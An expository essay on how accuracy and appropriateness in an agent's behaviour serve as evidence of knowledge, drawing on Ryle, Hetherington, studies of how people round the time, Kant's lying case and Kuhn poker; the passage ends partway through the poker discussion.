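# Accuracy and appropriateness as signs of knowledge in behaviour

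## Two ways to tell knowledge from behaviour

Accuracy and appropriateness are two standards for judging from an agent's behaviour whether it knows something. An answer is accurate if it represents things as they are, and appropriate if giving it helps the agent get what it wants. Observers can usually ignore the difference, because people who have the facts right tend to get what they want. But when an answer meets only one standard, observers who use different standards will disagree about whether the agent knows.

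The two standards come from several literatures, mainly the philosophy of knowledge and the psychology of perception, and no founding text presents them together. A more recent source is research on artificial agents, where people want to find out whether a machine that does well at a task knows anything about the world or is merely good at the task.

### The basic terms

A *response* is anything an agent does that an observer could take as evidence of what it knows, including answers to questions, movements and choices. In *The State of Knowing*, the philosopher Alan Millar describes telling from a companion's reaction, which could be wordless, that he has just seen his train coming and so knows that it is coming.

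A response is *accurate* if it, or what it represents, matches the facts. If a host says the bathroom is upstairs and it is, the response is accurate.

*Appropriateness* is how well a response serves the agent's aims in its situation. Someone who wants to stay dry and takes an umbrella on a rainy day has responded appropriately. A response can be appropriate in this sense without being polite or morally right, as when a burglar keeps quiet on the stairs. An observer needs some idea of what the agent wants to judge appropriateness, because the same response can serve one aim and defeat another.

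A response *tracks* a fact if the response would have been different had the fact been different. Guy Longworth quotes an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in *Knowledge as a Capacity* (2025). A child who says random times of day cannot tell the time, even if one of them happens to be right. The child can tell the time when its reports regularly agree with the hands of the clock, wherever the hands are.

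*Competent goal-pursuit* is reliable success at an aim, whether or not the agent represents the facts that make it possible. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) mentions a well-drilled circus seal that performs its tricks flawlessly. If the trick is to balance a ball, the seal may succeed every night without representing anything about why the ball stays up.

A *world model* is an internal structure that an agent can use to predict how its surroundings will change and what its actions will do. Adam Morton's *Accomplishment* gives an everyday example, though it does not use the term. A woman gets home during a flood through a maze of alleys and back streets, and when she finds one route blocked she takes another. On a dry day, a neighbour who had memorised a single route would have done just as well. The flood reveals the difference, because the woman can work out where a turning leads before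 she takes it. She need not be able to draw a map of the streets to do this, since, as Ryle remarks, people can know their way around their own parish and still be unable to draw or read a map of it.

A response can be accurate or inaccurate, and appropriate or inappropriate, which makes four combinations. Suppose a traveller wants to catch the 9.15 from platform 4, and her response is what she says about the train.

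| | Appropriate | Not appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | She says "9.15, platform 4", walks there and boards. | She recites the correct departure time of every train that day while her own leaves. |
| **Not accurate** | Her watch runs fast. She says that she has only two minutes left, hurries, and boards in good time. | She says "platform 2" and waits there while the train leaves from platform 4. |

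A response in the top left cell is both accurate and appropriate, but the agent may still be ignorant. If she had guessed the platform, a bystander would have heard the same correct statement and seen her board the same train. Ryle and the philosophers who followed him have tried to say what else knowledge involves.

### Getting things right

Ryle wrote *The Concept of Mind* to argue against the idea that intelligent behaviour is the effect of some hidden inner performance. He observes that people who know how to fish or play chess tend to do these things well, "correctly or efficiently or successfully". These adverbs mix the two standards, since correctness can depend on the facts, while efficiency and success depend on aims.

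Ryle does not think doing well is enough, though. A well-regulated clock keeps good time, but nobody calls it intelligent. An intelligent agent applies standards as well as meeting them, so it is ready to catch its own lapses and learn from other people's examples. David Löwenstein builds on this in *Know-how as Competence*, reading Ryle as treating know-how as an ability to do well in an activity through an understanding of what doing well takes. Competent goal-pursuit does not require this understanding, so the seal can have that competence without understanding anything.

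An observer may not be able to tell from a single performance whether it shows knowledge. A parrot might make the same remark as a humorist. A clown trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, but on purpose and after much rehearsal. Ryle argues that the clown's skill is a disposition, so a camera could not record it along with the tumble.

His account of factual knowledge has the same structure. In a passage that Longworth quotes, he writes that "know" is a capacity verb, which applies to someone who can "bring things off, or get things right". "Believe" is a tendency verb and implies no success. Longworth explains the contrast with two dispositions to tell people things. One person tells people what he thinks. When he turns out to be right, his disposition explains why he spoke but not why he was right, which also depended on how the world was. Another tells people things because they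 are true. Her disposition is to get things right, so it is no accident when she does. On this demanding form of the accuracy criterion, the observer looks for correct responses and for a capacity in the agent that explains why they are correct.

In *Knowledge as Potential for Action*, Stephen Hetherington takes the idea further than Ryle did. He argues that knowing a truth is a kind of knowing how, a view he calls practicalism. On this view, to know a truth is to be able to represent it accurately in various ways, such as by working it out, accepting it or asserting it.

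Hetherington's main example is a woman who is asked whether she knows that 58 + 68 = 126. She does the calculation, accepts the result and says "126". If she then looks inward for the belief behind these actions, she finds the calculating, the accepting and the speaking, but observes nothing that persists beyond them. The argument copies one by David Hume, who looked for a persisting self and found only passing perceptions. Hetherington proposes that the woman's knowledge is the abilities behind her actions, and that nothing further needs to underlie those abilities. The introspective part of the argument seems weak, because she cannot observe a persisting ability by looking inward either. Hetherington admits this in a note, but replies that people expect to find beliefs by looking inward and don't expect to find abilities that way.

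Hetherington raises the obvious objection himself, that she can answer "126" because she already knows the sum, and doesn't know it because she can answer. He replies with a regress argument from Ryle. Suppose that every skilful action needs guidance from some truth that the agent already knows. Applying that truth can itself be done skilfully or badly, so it would need guidance from a second truth about how to apply the first, the second would need a third, and nobody could ever begin. So at least some skilful action happens without guidance from a known truth. Hetherington accepts Ryle's argument only for the sake of discussion, so practicalism remains a live option that he has not proved.

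If all knowledge is know-how, he has to say how knowing a sum differs from knowing how to ride a bicycle. He distinguishes them by the aim of the action. Saying "126" in reply to the question is aimed at conveying a truth, and he calls such actions *knowing actions*. Riding a bicycle is an *intelligent action*, an exercise of skill, but probably none of the abilities it involves is aimed at conveying a truth. On this view, a cyclist's fine balance is good evidence that she can ride, but no evidence that she knows any fact about balance.

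It also follows that one right answer is only weak evidence of knowledge. Hetherington's truth condition is that most of the actual or possible actions that would express the knowledge must be true. A pupil who says "126" has performed only one of these actions. A teacher who wants to know more will ask what 126 minus 58 is, or suggest 125 and see whether the pupil agrees.

Hetherington follows the philosopher Richard Campbell in using "true" broadly. In this sense, a kick or a friend can be true, meaning reliable and faithful, and an action is true when it *treats* things as they are, whether or not it represents them. This brings the accuracy criterion much closer to appropriateness. If a clean swimming stroke can be true, the cyclist fails to count as a knower only because the cyclist doesn't aim to convey anything, and a critic might wonder why that aim should matter so much.

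The more familiar objection to practicalism is that one can know something without asserting it or acting on it. A person may know the capital of Mongolia for fifty years and never have occasion to mention it, which would be impossible if knowing it consisted in mentioning it.

But Hetherington identifies knowledge with the ability, not with its exercise, and a person can have an ability without exercising it. Someone asleep still knows most of what she knew at bedtime. A man who looks at a barn without consciously noting that its roof is red knows the colour if he could picture or describe it when asked, even if nobody ever asks. This answers the objection, and it also means that silence is poor evidence of ignorance. The person may have had no occasion to speak, or may have had a reason to say something false.

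The objector's second point is harder to answer. Knowledge can survive without the asserting, the acting or even the remembering, but it seems not to survive without the belief. "He knows it but doesn't act as if he does" is an odd remark that circumstances might explain, whereas "he knows it but doesn't believe it" sounds like a contradiction. If it is one, then knowledge requires belief, contrary to Hetherington's view that belief is just one item in a bundle of abilities.

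Hetherington replies with a case that Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel adapted from Colin Radford. Kate has studied for a history exam. With time running out, she reaches a question about the year Elizabeth I died, panics, and cannot recall the answer. She writes "1603" with no confidence, and it is correct. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel surveyed people about the case, and a significant proportion said that she knew the date but did not believe it. Hetherington agrees. He thinks she still has knowledge, but that the missing belief weakens it, since she would hedge if she could and might have left the question blank had the exam not forced an answer. The case is not decisive, because one can also say that Kate faintly believes the date, or that her answer was a lucky guess helped by some study. An examiner who saw only her script could not choose between these descriptions, because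 her written answer would be the same under each.

### Acting in the light of the facts

John Hyman and Michael Kremer offer another reading of Ryle, which Longworth, with some reservations, thinks is the best. On this reading, knowledge is a capacity to do things in a certain manner, namely in the light of the facts, rather than a capacity to do anything in particular, such as make correct statements. Longworth calls it an adverbial capacity. A person who knows that the ice is thin can skate, feel nervous or change her afternoon plans in the light of that fact, and each of these would express her knowledge as well as a statement would.

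Longworth argues for going beyond "getting things right". Whether someone gets something right depends partly on her and partly on how things are, so a capacity that explains her getting it right must explain why the two match. If the capacity were only a fact about her, the match would remain a coincidence. Exercising the capacity must therefore itself involve the facts, as acting because of a fact does.

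In the key passage, Ryle says we can explain why a skater stays away from the middle by what he *knows* about the thin ice, or by what he merely *believes* about it. Ryle claims that "because" has a different meaning in each explanation. Longworth develops this with a skater named Edmund, who keeps to the edge because the middle has thawed. Longworth calls this explanation external if Edmund keeps to the edge because there is no ice in the middle to skate on, whatever he thinks. He calls it internal if the thaw is Edmund's own reason for keeping to the edge. Both explanations require that the middle has thawed, but Longworth argues that the internal one also requires Edmund to know that it has.

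A case by Jennifer Hornsby, which Longworth quotes in full, supports this further demand. Edmund believes that the ice in the middle of the pond is dangerously thin because a normally reliable friend told him so, and he keeps to the edge. The friend had no view about the ice. He made up the story because he wanted Edmund out of the middle for some reason of his own. The ice in the middle happens to be thin.

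Edmund meets both standards. His belief is accurate, and keeping to the edge keeps him out of the water, which is presumably what he wants. A spectator on the bank would put him in the top left cell with the traveller who caught her train. Yet Hornsby denies that he keeps to the edge because the ice is thin, and it is hard to disagree. Where he skates depends on what his friend wants rather than on the thickness of the ice. If the ice had been a foot thick, the friend, who had not looked and did not care, would presumably have told the same story, and Edmund would have skated in the same place.

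Edmund is not to blame, since he had good reason to trust his friend. His case is one of many that go back to Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, which persuaded most philosophers that a belief can be true and well justified without being knowledge. The case matters for anyone judging knowledge by behaviour because nothing in the way Edmund skates shows that the tip was groundless.

Observing how someone behaves when circumstances change might show whether they have knowledge. Millar discusses a traveller who asks a stranger whether a certain road leads to the cathedral. The stranger has no idea, says "yes" out of mischief, and happens to be right. If nothing else happens, the traveller reaches the cathedral just as someone who knew the way would. But if a passer-by catches up with him and reveals that the stranger was making it up, the traveller may well give up his belief and stop. Someone who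 knew the road would have had grounds to carry on. Millar concludes that knowledge tends to bring security, meaning a belief's potential to persist in situations that a person might well meet. He adds that the person who knows may do no better on a particular day. An observer therefore can't tell from an uneventful walk whether the traveller knows the way, but can learn quite a lot from how he responds to the passer-by.

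Varying the circumstances also has limits. Millar points out that an ability to recognise things holds only in a certain kind of environment. Someone can tell roses by looking as long as nearly everything that looks like a rose is one. If the flower beds are filled with good artificial roses, the same person loses the ability, even though she judges exactly as before and even when the flower in front of her is real. So before calling a response a case of tracking, the observer has to decide which alternatives matter, and he can't settle that by observing the behaviour. Knowledge must also involve more than tracking. The mercury in a thermometer would have stood lower if the room had been colder, but nobody thinks the thermometer knows how warm it is.

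An observer would look for different things under the two readings of Ryle. On Hetherington's view, he should attend to responses that aim at truth and check whether they reliably hit it. On the view of Hyman and Kremer, he can use any response, provided that the fact is the agent's reason for it. Suppose a cyclist swerves round a pothole. Hetherington does not count riding as a knowing action, so the swerve would seem to be only skill. For Hyman and Kremer, if her reason for swerving was that the pothole was there, she knew it was there. The second description seems closer to what most people would say. Hetherington objects that Kremer's reading of Ryle relates knowledge to action only as cause to effect, when the two should be related as an ability is to its exercise.

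Longworth thinks the skating case supports the claim that nobody acts in the light of a fact without knowing it, but not the further claim that knowing a fact just is being able to act in its light. John Cook Wilson, an Oxford philosopher of the generation before Ryle's, thought that knowledge was instead a capacity to bring a fact to conscious awareness. Longworth illustrates the difference with a comparison from Aristotle. Sight only shows people things, yet they could hardly act without it. Knowledge might likewise only make people aware of facts, while a separate capacity lets them act on those facts as reasons. Longworth does not choose between the two views, and he grants that there is "perhaps something a little scholastic" about the choice.

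The choice between these views matters more for interpreting behaviour than he suggests. If Cook Wilson is right, a man who skates straight out to the middle may know that the ice is thin and be failing at something else. Even on the other view, the skater may know it but be unable to bring it to mind at that moment. Longworth stresses that a person can know a fact while acting without acting in the light of it. So a response that ignores a fact does not prove ignorance of it, just as Edmund's well-placed skating did not prove knowledge.

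### Luck in getting what one wants

Edmund's belief is true by luck. Desires can also be satisfied by luck, which Morton illustrates with three bad bakers who each want a pound cake and get a perfect one. Alice pours out flour, butter and sugar at random, and they happen to come to about a pound each. Bruce follows a recipe that calls for 325 degrees, but his oven measures in centigrade. The cake would burn if a wiring fault didn't bring the temperature down to exactly 160. Charles knows his oven and follows a good recipe. He doesn't beat the eggs very hard and adds a fair amount of liquid, which happens to suit the low air pressure where he lives. He would have done the same at sea level in normal weather, and the cake would have failed.

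All three have satisfied a desire, but Morton says none of them has an *accomplishment*. He compares this to the familiar point that a true belief may fall short of knowledge. When someone knows that p, very often she believes p because p is the case, whereas when someone accomplishes p, very often p is the case because she wanted it. Morton illustrates these opposite directions with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a detective follows a shopper who is carrying a list and writes down what the shopper buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the shopper has bought the wrong things, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the record is wrong.

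Accuracy corresponds to the detective's record and appropriateness to the shopping list. Both can result from luck or be to the agent's credit. Morton thinks people care about the difference in both cases because they rely on one another for information and for getting things done, and someone who succeeded by luck, as Alice did with her cake, is unlikely to succeed on the next similar occasion.

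An observer who has ruled out luck in the action has learned that the agent is competent. Morton argues, with qualifications, that the observer may also infer knowledge, because the standard way of explaining an accomplishment is to appeal to knowledge. His example is Fred, an expert at swatting flies, who understands that they take off backwards and can closely follow one as it meanders. When Fred hits a fly that has eluded everybody else, the hit is explained by a series of true beliefs that would have changed as the fly changed course. A single true belief about the fly's position would not explain it, since Fred could have had that belief and missed. Similarly, people can explain how the woman in the flood got home by saying that she knew that part of town, without having any idea which streets she had in mind.

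This inference is not always safe, because Ryle's seal succeeds as reliably as Fred does, and its success is due to its trainer. Morton also claims only a general tendency. He imagines a man who swings at a fly's reflection, mistaking it for the fly. The mirror falls, the startled fly moves to a spot where the man can aim properly, and he swats it. Morton counts this as an accomplishment, although a false belief about where the fly was helped cause it.

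## Rounding the time for a stranger

A stranger in the street asks a woman for the time. Her digital watch shows 3:28, and she says "half past three". Reading the figures aloud would have been more exact and probably easier, but few people would say she had made a mistake, and the stranger may be better off with the rounded answer.

Suppose the stranger is meeting a friend at four. Both answers tell him that he has about half an hour, but "half past three" takes less arithmetic. If he is meeting the friend at half past three, the two minutes matter, because at 3:28 he is still on time. The woman doesn't know his plans, but she can guess. Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, point out that people start most activities on the hour or the half hour, and that only train timetables regularly go down to the minute. So unless he gives her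 a reason to think otherwise, a round time will probably serve him as well as an exact one and be easier to use.

In *The preference for approximation*, Solt, Cummins and Palmović (2017) tested whether round times are easier to use. They showed 34 German speakers lists of train departure times, followed by one more time, and asked whether it had been on the list. Participants answered correctly in about 80 per cent of cases when the times were multiples of five minutes, and in 77 per cent when they were not. That advantage disappeared with the longest lists, and it may exist only because round times have shorter names. The results were clearer in a second experiment, in which 22 people checked sums such as 3:45 plus 30 minutes. They were right 93 per cent of the time when the starting time was on a quarter hour, 90 per cent when it was another multiple of five, and about 85 per cent when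 it was a time like 3:48. They also took about a third of a second longer over times like 3:48 than over quarter hours.

An exact figure may even give a listener a less accurate idea of the quantity. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (2022), Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein had people read numbers and later recall them approximately. People came closer to the exact values after reading round numbers than after reading the exact values.

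### Asking for the time in Paris and Lille

Van der Henst and colleagues asked people for the time in three public places in France. The experimenters did not know the exact time and did not look at anyone's watch, so they could not tell whether a particular person had rounded. They estimated the proportion of people who rounded from the whole set of answers.

If people read their watches to the minute at random moments, a fifth of their answers should be multiples of five. Suppose instead that a proportion r of them round to a multiple of five. A fifth of the others will also give a multiple of five, because their watches happen to show one. The proportion of answers that are multiples of five, m, is then r + 0.2(1 − r), so r = (m − 0.2) / 0.8. This makes r 0 when a fifth of the answers are multiples of five and 1 when all of them are.

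| Watch and request | Multiples of five | Estimated rounders |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue, plain request (Paris campus) | 98% | 97% |
| Digital, plain request (Paris campus) | 65.8% | 57% |
| Analogue, plain request (Lille) | 95.5% | 94% |
| Analogue, asker is setting his watch (Lille) | 59.5% | 49% |
| Analogue, appointment 16 to 30 minutes away (Paris park) | 97.5% | 97% |
| Analogue, appointment 0 to 14 minutes away (Paris park) | 79.7% | 75% |

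People might round because they are lazy. An analogue watch usually marks only every fifth minute, so its wearer saves effort by rounding, whereas someone with a digital watch has to do extra work to round. To compare the two, the experimenters approached only male science students at the entrance of the Jussieu science campus, because digital watches were unusually popular among them. Of the 38 students with digital watches who answered, 25 gave a multiple of five, but only about eight would have done so if nobody had rounded. This suggests that more than half of them rounded. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but chance is very unlikely to explain so many multiples of five.

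In a shopping centre in Lille, the experimenter held a wristwatch in his hand and told some people that it was going wrong before he asked for the time. Of these people, 49 per cent rounded, against 94 per cent of those who heard the plain request. Laziness and distrust of their own watches may well explain the 49 per cent. But the people who heard the plain request were presumably no lazier and no more distrustful, so the difference of 45 points needs another explanation. Van der Henst and colleagues think that people were responding to what the asker needed.

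In the Luxembourg Gardens, the experimenters hinted more subtly by mentioning an appointment on the next hour or half hour without saying they needed the exact time. Almost everyone rounded when the appointment was more than a quarter of an hour away, but in the last 14 minutes a quarter of people gave the time to the minute. As the appointment gets closer, each minute is a larger part of the time left and is more likely to affect what the asker should do. The two experimenters had not heard the prediction, which makes it less likely that they asked more urgently as the appointment approached. The effect was small, however.

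Only the students on the campus had digital watches, and nobody asked them to help set a watch, so the experiments don't show whether they would have rounded less often for that purpose. A student with a digital watch may have rounded because he thought it was a minute or two out, or from habit, with no thought for the stranger. But neither doubt about the watch nor habit explains why people round less often when the asker needs the exact minute.

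Gibbs and Bryant (2008) ran four more experiments on people's answers to time questions, reported in *Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions*. They also concluded that people try to give the answer most useful to the listener. They add that speakers use pauses and words like "um" to help the listener infer, for example, that a rounded answer is good enough.

Mühlenbernd and Solt (2022), in *Modeling (im)precision in context*, did not have to estimate who had rounded. They asked 499 English speakers online to imagine that they had witnessed a car accident, and showed them the time on a clock. Participants then reported the time to either a police officer taking a statement or a neighbour at a party. Many who had seen a time like 8:28 rounded it, more often for the neighbour than for the officer.

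Participants also gave reasons for their answers, which suggest that concern for the listener only partly explains rounding. Of the 244 people who spoke to the neighbour, 52 mentioned habit or convention, 22 their own ease and 14 the listener's. But people may not be good judges of why they round. They may also care about the impression they make. In *Context, precision, and social perception*, Beltrama, Solt and Burnett found that listeners judge a speaker's status and friendliness differently depending on whether she says "forty-nine minutes" or "about fifty minutes".

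Uncertainty is the easiest motive for rounding to model formally. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020), by Egré, Spector, Mortier and Verheyen, models the word "around" as used by an uncertain speaker. They acknowledge that the model does not cover people who know the exact value and round it anyway, as the woman with the digital watch does.

### Is it true that it is half past three?

If "half past three" is false at 3:28, the woman's answer is appropriate but inaccurate, like the traveller's remark that she had only two minutes to catch her train. On some accounts of such answers in philosophy and linguistics, however, what the woman said is true.

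In *Truthfulness and Relevance*, Wilson and Sperber (2002) argue that listeners expect speakers to be relevant, not literally truthful. In their theory, an utterance's relevance increases with the number of true conclusions a listener can draw from it and decreases with the effort he needs to draw them. Someone who hears "I will be ready in a second" concludes that the speaker will be ready soon, and if she is, he has learned something true from a literally false sentence. Van der Henst and colleagues explain rounding in the same way. The stranger hears "half past three" and concludes that he has plenty of time before his meeting at four, which is true. On this view, the speaker's words can be literally false as long as the listener's conclusions are true.

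The philosopher David Lewis gave a different account in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). He took up J. L. Austin's question of whether it is true that France is hexagonal. Austin thought the description might be good enough for a general but not for a geographer, and saw no point in insisting that it was either true or false. Lewis replied that it is true enough under loose standards of precision but not under strict ones, and that the standards change with the conversation. If someone says that Italy is shaped like a boot and nobody objects, the standards are loose, and "France is hexagonal" is true enough too. If someone objects that Italy differs from a boot, the standards rise and France no longer counts as hexagonal. A stranger who holds up a faulty watch raises the standards in the same way, so "half past three" is no longer good enough.

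Van der Henst and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that a rule of truthfulness governs conversation, and they name Lewis as one of its defenders. But if standards shift as Lewis says, a truthful speaker can round for a passer-by and give the minute to someone setting a watch, which is roughly what people did. Lewis's account explains less well why students with digital watches would round. "3:28" is true under any standard, so a rule of truthfulness allows them to round but gives them no reason to make the effort, whereas relevance does. So one can accept Lewis's account of when a rounded answer is true and Wilson and Sperber's account of why people give it.

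The linguist Manfred Krifka attributes this looseness to the scale people use. As Solt and colleagues describe his view, a speaker can report the time to the minute, or on a coarser scale of five minutes, quarter hours, half hours or hours. At 2:41, she can say "2:41", "2:40" or "2:45", depending on the scale. On the quarter-hour scale, half past three is the nearest mark for any time between about 3:23 and 3:37, so the woman's answer is true at 3:28 but would have been false at 3:20.

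On this reading, she has given up precision but not accuracy. *Precision* is how finely a response distinguishes between possibilities. "3:28" picks out a single minute, whereas "half past three" on the quarter-hour scale covers about fifteen. A person who says "3:28" when it is twenty to four has given a precise but inaccurate answer. Mühlenbernd and Solt give an example in which a less precise answer is more likely to be accurate. A witness knows only that an accident happened from 8:26 to 8:34. She has one chance in nine of being right if she says "8:32", but seven in nine if she says "about 8:30" and this covers the times from 8:27 to 8:33.

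The woman's answer should be judged on a scale that suits what the stranger is likely to need and expect. Otherwise, any answer could count as true on a coarse enough scale. At 3:28, "three o'clock" is correct to the nearest hour, but the stranger would not expect such coarse rounding and might miss his meeting. Once the scale is settled, only the time determines whether the answer is true.

Peter Lasersohn, another linguist, argues in *Pragmatic Halos* (1999) that "it is half past three" is strictly true only at 3:30. On his view, it is false at 3:28, but close enough to the truth for most purposes, so people let it pass. *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp* (Katzir and Ariel, 2026) reports experiments that seem to support this view. Participants read statements such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl" and then learned the actual number. When a statement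 was out by three, they were more likely to call it a reasonable description if its number was round. In another experiment, participants were asked whether, according to the speaker, there were 27–33 marbles in the bowl. Only about a tenth agreed, and agreement was hardly higher for 30 than for a number like 32. When Katzir and Ariel replaced the range with "close to 30", 37 per cent agreed. People seem to take "30" to mean exactly 30, and then to forgive a speaker who is slightly out.

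The result may not apply when a stranger asks the time on the street, because Katzir and Ariel deliberately left out any hint of why the number mattered. Their participants also judged numbers of objects, and some linguists think that people interpret measurements more loosely than counts. But the view that "8:30" is simply false at 8:28 has a difficulty too. Mühlenbernd and Solt fitted a model based on this view to their results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-fitting weight for how much speakers care that their words are literally true was 0.22 for the police station and 0.02 for the party. Speakers in the model also benefit from being close to the truth, so these people were not indifferent to the facts. Still, it seems odd to say that people at parties hardly care whether what they say is true. It is more natural to say that they were speaking truly on a coarser scale.

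### Asserting only what one knows

Many philosophers accept the *knowledge norm of assertion*, which says that people should assert something only if they know it. John Turri defends the norm partly by pointing out that people ask "Do you know what time it is?" when they want to be told the time, and challenge a statement by asking how the speaker knows. He also thinks the norm applies to every assertion. If someone objects "You don't know that", it would be silly to reply that you know most of the things you say.

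Rounding looks like a counterexample to the norm. Nobody can know something false, so if "half past three" is false at 3:28, the woman has asserted something she doesn't know. She also can't plead that she had good evidence for her answer, as someone whose watch had stopped could, because she had just read 3:28. By this reasoning, nearly everyone with an analogue watch in the experiments would have broken the norm if asked at 3:28, yet it is hard to imagine anyone complaining.

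The conflict disappears if she was speaking on a coarse scale, because she knows that it is half past three to the nearest quarter of an hour. On Wilson and Sperber's account, we can say that she asserted what she meant the stranger to gather, which she also knows. Lasersohn's account is harder to combine with the norm because it treats the sentence as strictly false. The norm would then have to permit assertions that are only close to something the speaker knows, which is weaker than the norm Turri defends.

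The stranger could test this by asking, "Exactly half past?" The woman would probably say "Well, 3:28", and she would not feel she was taking anything back. If she had claimed that it was exactly 3:30, she would have had to withdraw the claim. This suggests that she had asserted only that it was about 3:30, so rounding gives no good reason to reject the norm.

Sometimes the norm even favours rounding. If the woman's watch may be two minutes out, she doesn't know that it is 3:28, but she does know that it is about half past three, so an exact figure might mislead the stranger. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that listeners rely more on finely graded expressions, unless they doubt that the speaker is cooperative or well informed. They argue that a speaker should give a precise number only if the precision is justified and useful. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), speakers can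 also use a round number to show that they are less committed to the exact value. So some of the people in Lille who rounded for the man with the faulty watch may have told him as much as they knew.

### Asking again

A stranger who hears only "half past three" cannot tell how precise the woman's knowledge of the time is. She would have said the same if her watch had read 3:30, if it had stopped at half past three that morning, or if she had seen a clock a while ago and was estimating. Her answer tracks the time only roughly, since she would probably have given it at 3:29 or 3:31 too. If knowledge is a capacity, as Ryle held, she has exercised only part of that capacity.

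He can learn more by giving her a reason to be exact, such as telling her that he wants to set his watch. If she now says "3:28", she had the exact time available when she rounded it, unless she made the figure up. A person with only a rough idea of the time would have had no more exact answer to give. If he checks her answer against a reliable clock and it matches, he can rule out that she invented it or that her watch is wrong.

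The change in her answer is also evidence that she has understood something about him. Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that people attend to what strangers have in mind even in an exchange this short. In the Luxembourg Gardens, the askers made the same kind of request throughout, and people gave the minute more often when it was more likely to matter. A simpler explanation, that people give the minute to anyone who is holding a watch, could account for the results in Lille but not for these.

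Each person in these experiments answered only once, however, so the results show how groups adjust but not whether any one person would. A rounded answer also does not show that someone lacks the exact time. About half the people in Lille rounded even for the man who was setting his watch. Some may have distrusted their watches, and others may not have wanted to work out the minute. The man could have found out which by asking whether their watches were right.

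## Lying and bluffing with full knowledge

People who round the time usually want to help, even if they leave out part of what they know. A liar uses what he knows to give an answer he thinks is false. Immanuel Kant's *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797) discusses a murderer who comes to the door and asks the householder whether the man he is after is inside. The man is the householder's friend and is hiding upstairs. The householder has to say yes or no, and he says "no".

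In his essay on the murderer at the door, Kant condemned the householder's lie. According to Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, no other work of Kant's has done more to scare students off his moral theory. But whether the householder may lie is a separate question from what his answer shows about his knowledge.

The householder's answer is inaccurate, but appropriate if it makes the murderer leave. The traveller whose fast watch made her hurry for her train also said something inaccurate that served her aims, but she was wrong about the time. The householder has made no mistake. He says "no" because his friend is upstairs, so he is acting in the light of that fact. On Hyman and Kremer's reading of Ryle, the lie expresses the householder's knowledge just as a truthful answer would. Hetherington can say that the householder is able to represent the truth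 accurately but chooses not to.

Kant adds that the friend may have slipped out without the householder noticing. The householder's "no" would then be true, although he meant it as a lie, and an honest "yes" would be false. Kant uses this case to argue that a liar is responsible for whatever follows, for instance if the murderer leaves and meets the friend in the street. The case also shows how little an observer can conclude from the truth of one answer, since this liar says something true only because he is mistaken about where his friend is.

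If the friend had never come to the house, the householder would still have said "no", and meant it. His answer is the same whether or not his friend is there. A murderer who understood this would learn nothing from the answer, even though the householder knows where his friend is and answers as he does for that reason.

### How much an answer gives away

A more cunning householder might lie in both situations. Kant imagines that neighbours might catch the murderer while he searches the house. The householder could therefore say "yes" whenever his friend has fled elsewhere, to keep the murderer busy, and "no" whenever his friend is upstairs. All his answers would be false, but a murderer who worked out the pattern could find the friend every time by believing the opposite of what he heard.

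*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is where the friend is and Y is the answer, then

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of a place x and an answer y, and p(x, y) is the probability of getting both together. If the answer has nothing to do with the place, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), the logarithm is 0, and the answer carries no information. An equivalent formula is I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). Here H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) is the uncertainty about X before hearing the answer, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

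Suppose that the friend is upstairs half the time and the householder always answers falsely. Only two combinations occur, "upstairs" with "no" and "elsewhere" with "yes", and each has probability 1/2. Each place and each answer also has probability 1/2, so p(x) p(y) is 1/4. The ratio of p(x, y) to p(x) p(y) is therefore 2, and log₂ 2 is 1. The mutual information is (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1) = 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two equally likely answers, even though the householder's accuracy is 0 per cent.

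| How the householder answers | Accuracy | Information about the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Always truthfully | 100% | 1 bit |
| Truthfully nine times in ten | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| By tossing a coin | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always "no" | 50% | 0 bits |
| Falsely nine times in ten | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Always falsely | 0% | 1 bit |

Someone who wants to hide his knowledge on a true-or-false test must be right as often as he is wrong. A pupil who gets all 20 questions wrong reveals that he knows the answers, because a guesser would do that less than once in a million tests.

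These figures describe a habit of answering, and someone who hears a single "no" from a stranger doesn't know the stranger's habits. Other people's habits matter too. *Lying, Deception and Kant* (Pruss, 2001) gives Kant's reasoning that if everybody lied to murderers at the door, no murderer would believe them and the lie would fail. How badly it would fail depends on how people lied. Murderers would learn nothing from asking if people always said "no", but they would learn the truth if people always said the opposite of it.

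Answers that carry a full bit of information do not prove that the speaker is lying, or even that she knows the answer. A neighbour who has mixed up the names of twins will give the wrong name whenever someone asks her which twin has just walked past, even though she is trying to help. Her answers are as inaccurate as those of the householder who always lies, and just as informative. They show that she can tell the twins apart, but she has a false belief about which is which, while the householder has no false belief about his friend.

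### Bluffing with a jack

The householder can hide what he knows by always saying "no", since this loses him nothing. A poker player usually does worse if she bets the same on every hand. She wants to bet more on good cards than on bad ones, but her opponent can learn from her bets. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* introduces a version of the game small enough to solve completely.

Each of two players puts one unit into the pot and draws a card from a pack containing a jack, a queen and a king (numbered 1, 2 and 3 by Kuhn). The first player either bets one more unit or passes. If she bets, the second player can either match the bet, in which case the higher card wins, or give up and lose the unit he has already put in. If she passes, he can either pass too, in which case the higher card wins, or bet, in which case she has to match his bet or give up.

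Kuhn found a family of best strategies for the first player. In one, she opens with a bet every time she has the king, never when she has the queen, and one time in three when she has the jack. The king is sure to win, so she bets to raise the stakes. Betting with the queen achieves nothing, because the opponent will give up with a worse card and match the bet with a better one, as the mathematics magazine Plus explains for a similar game. The jack loses any comparison of cards, so she can win with it only if an opponent with the queen gives up.

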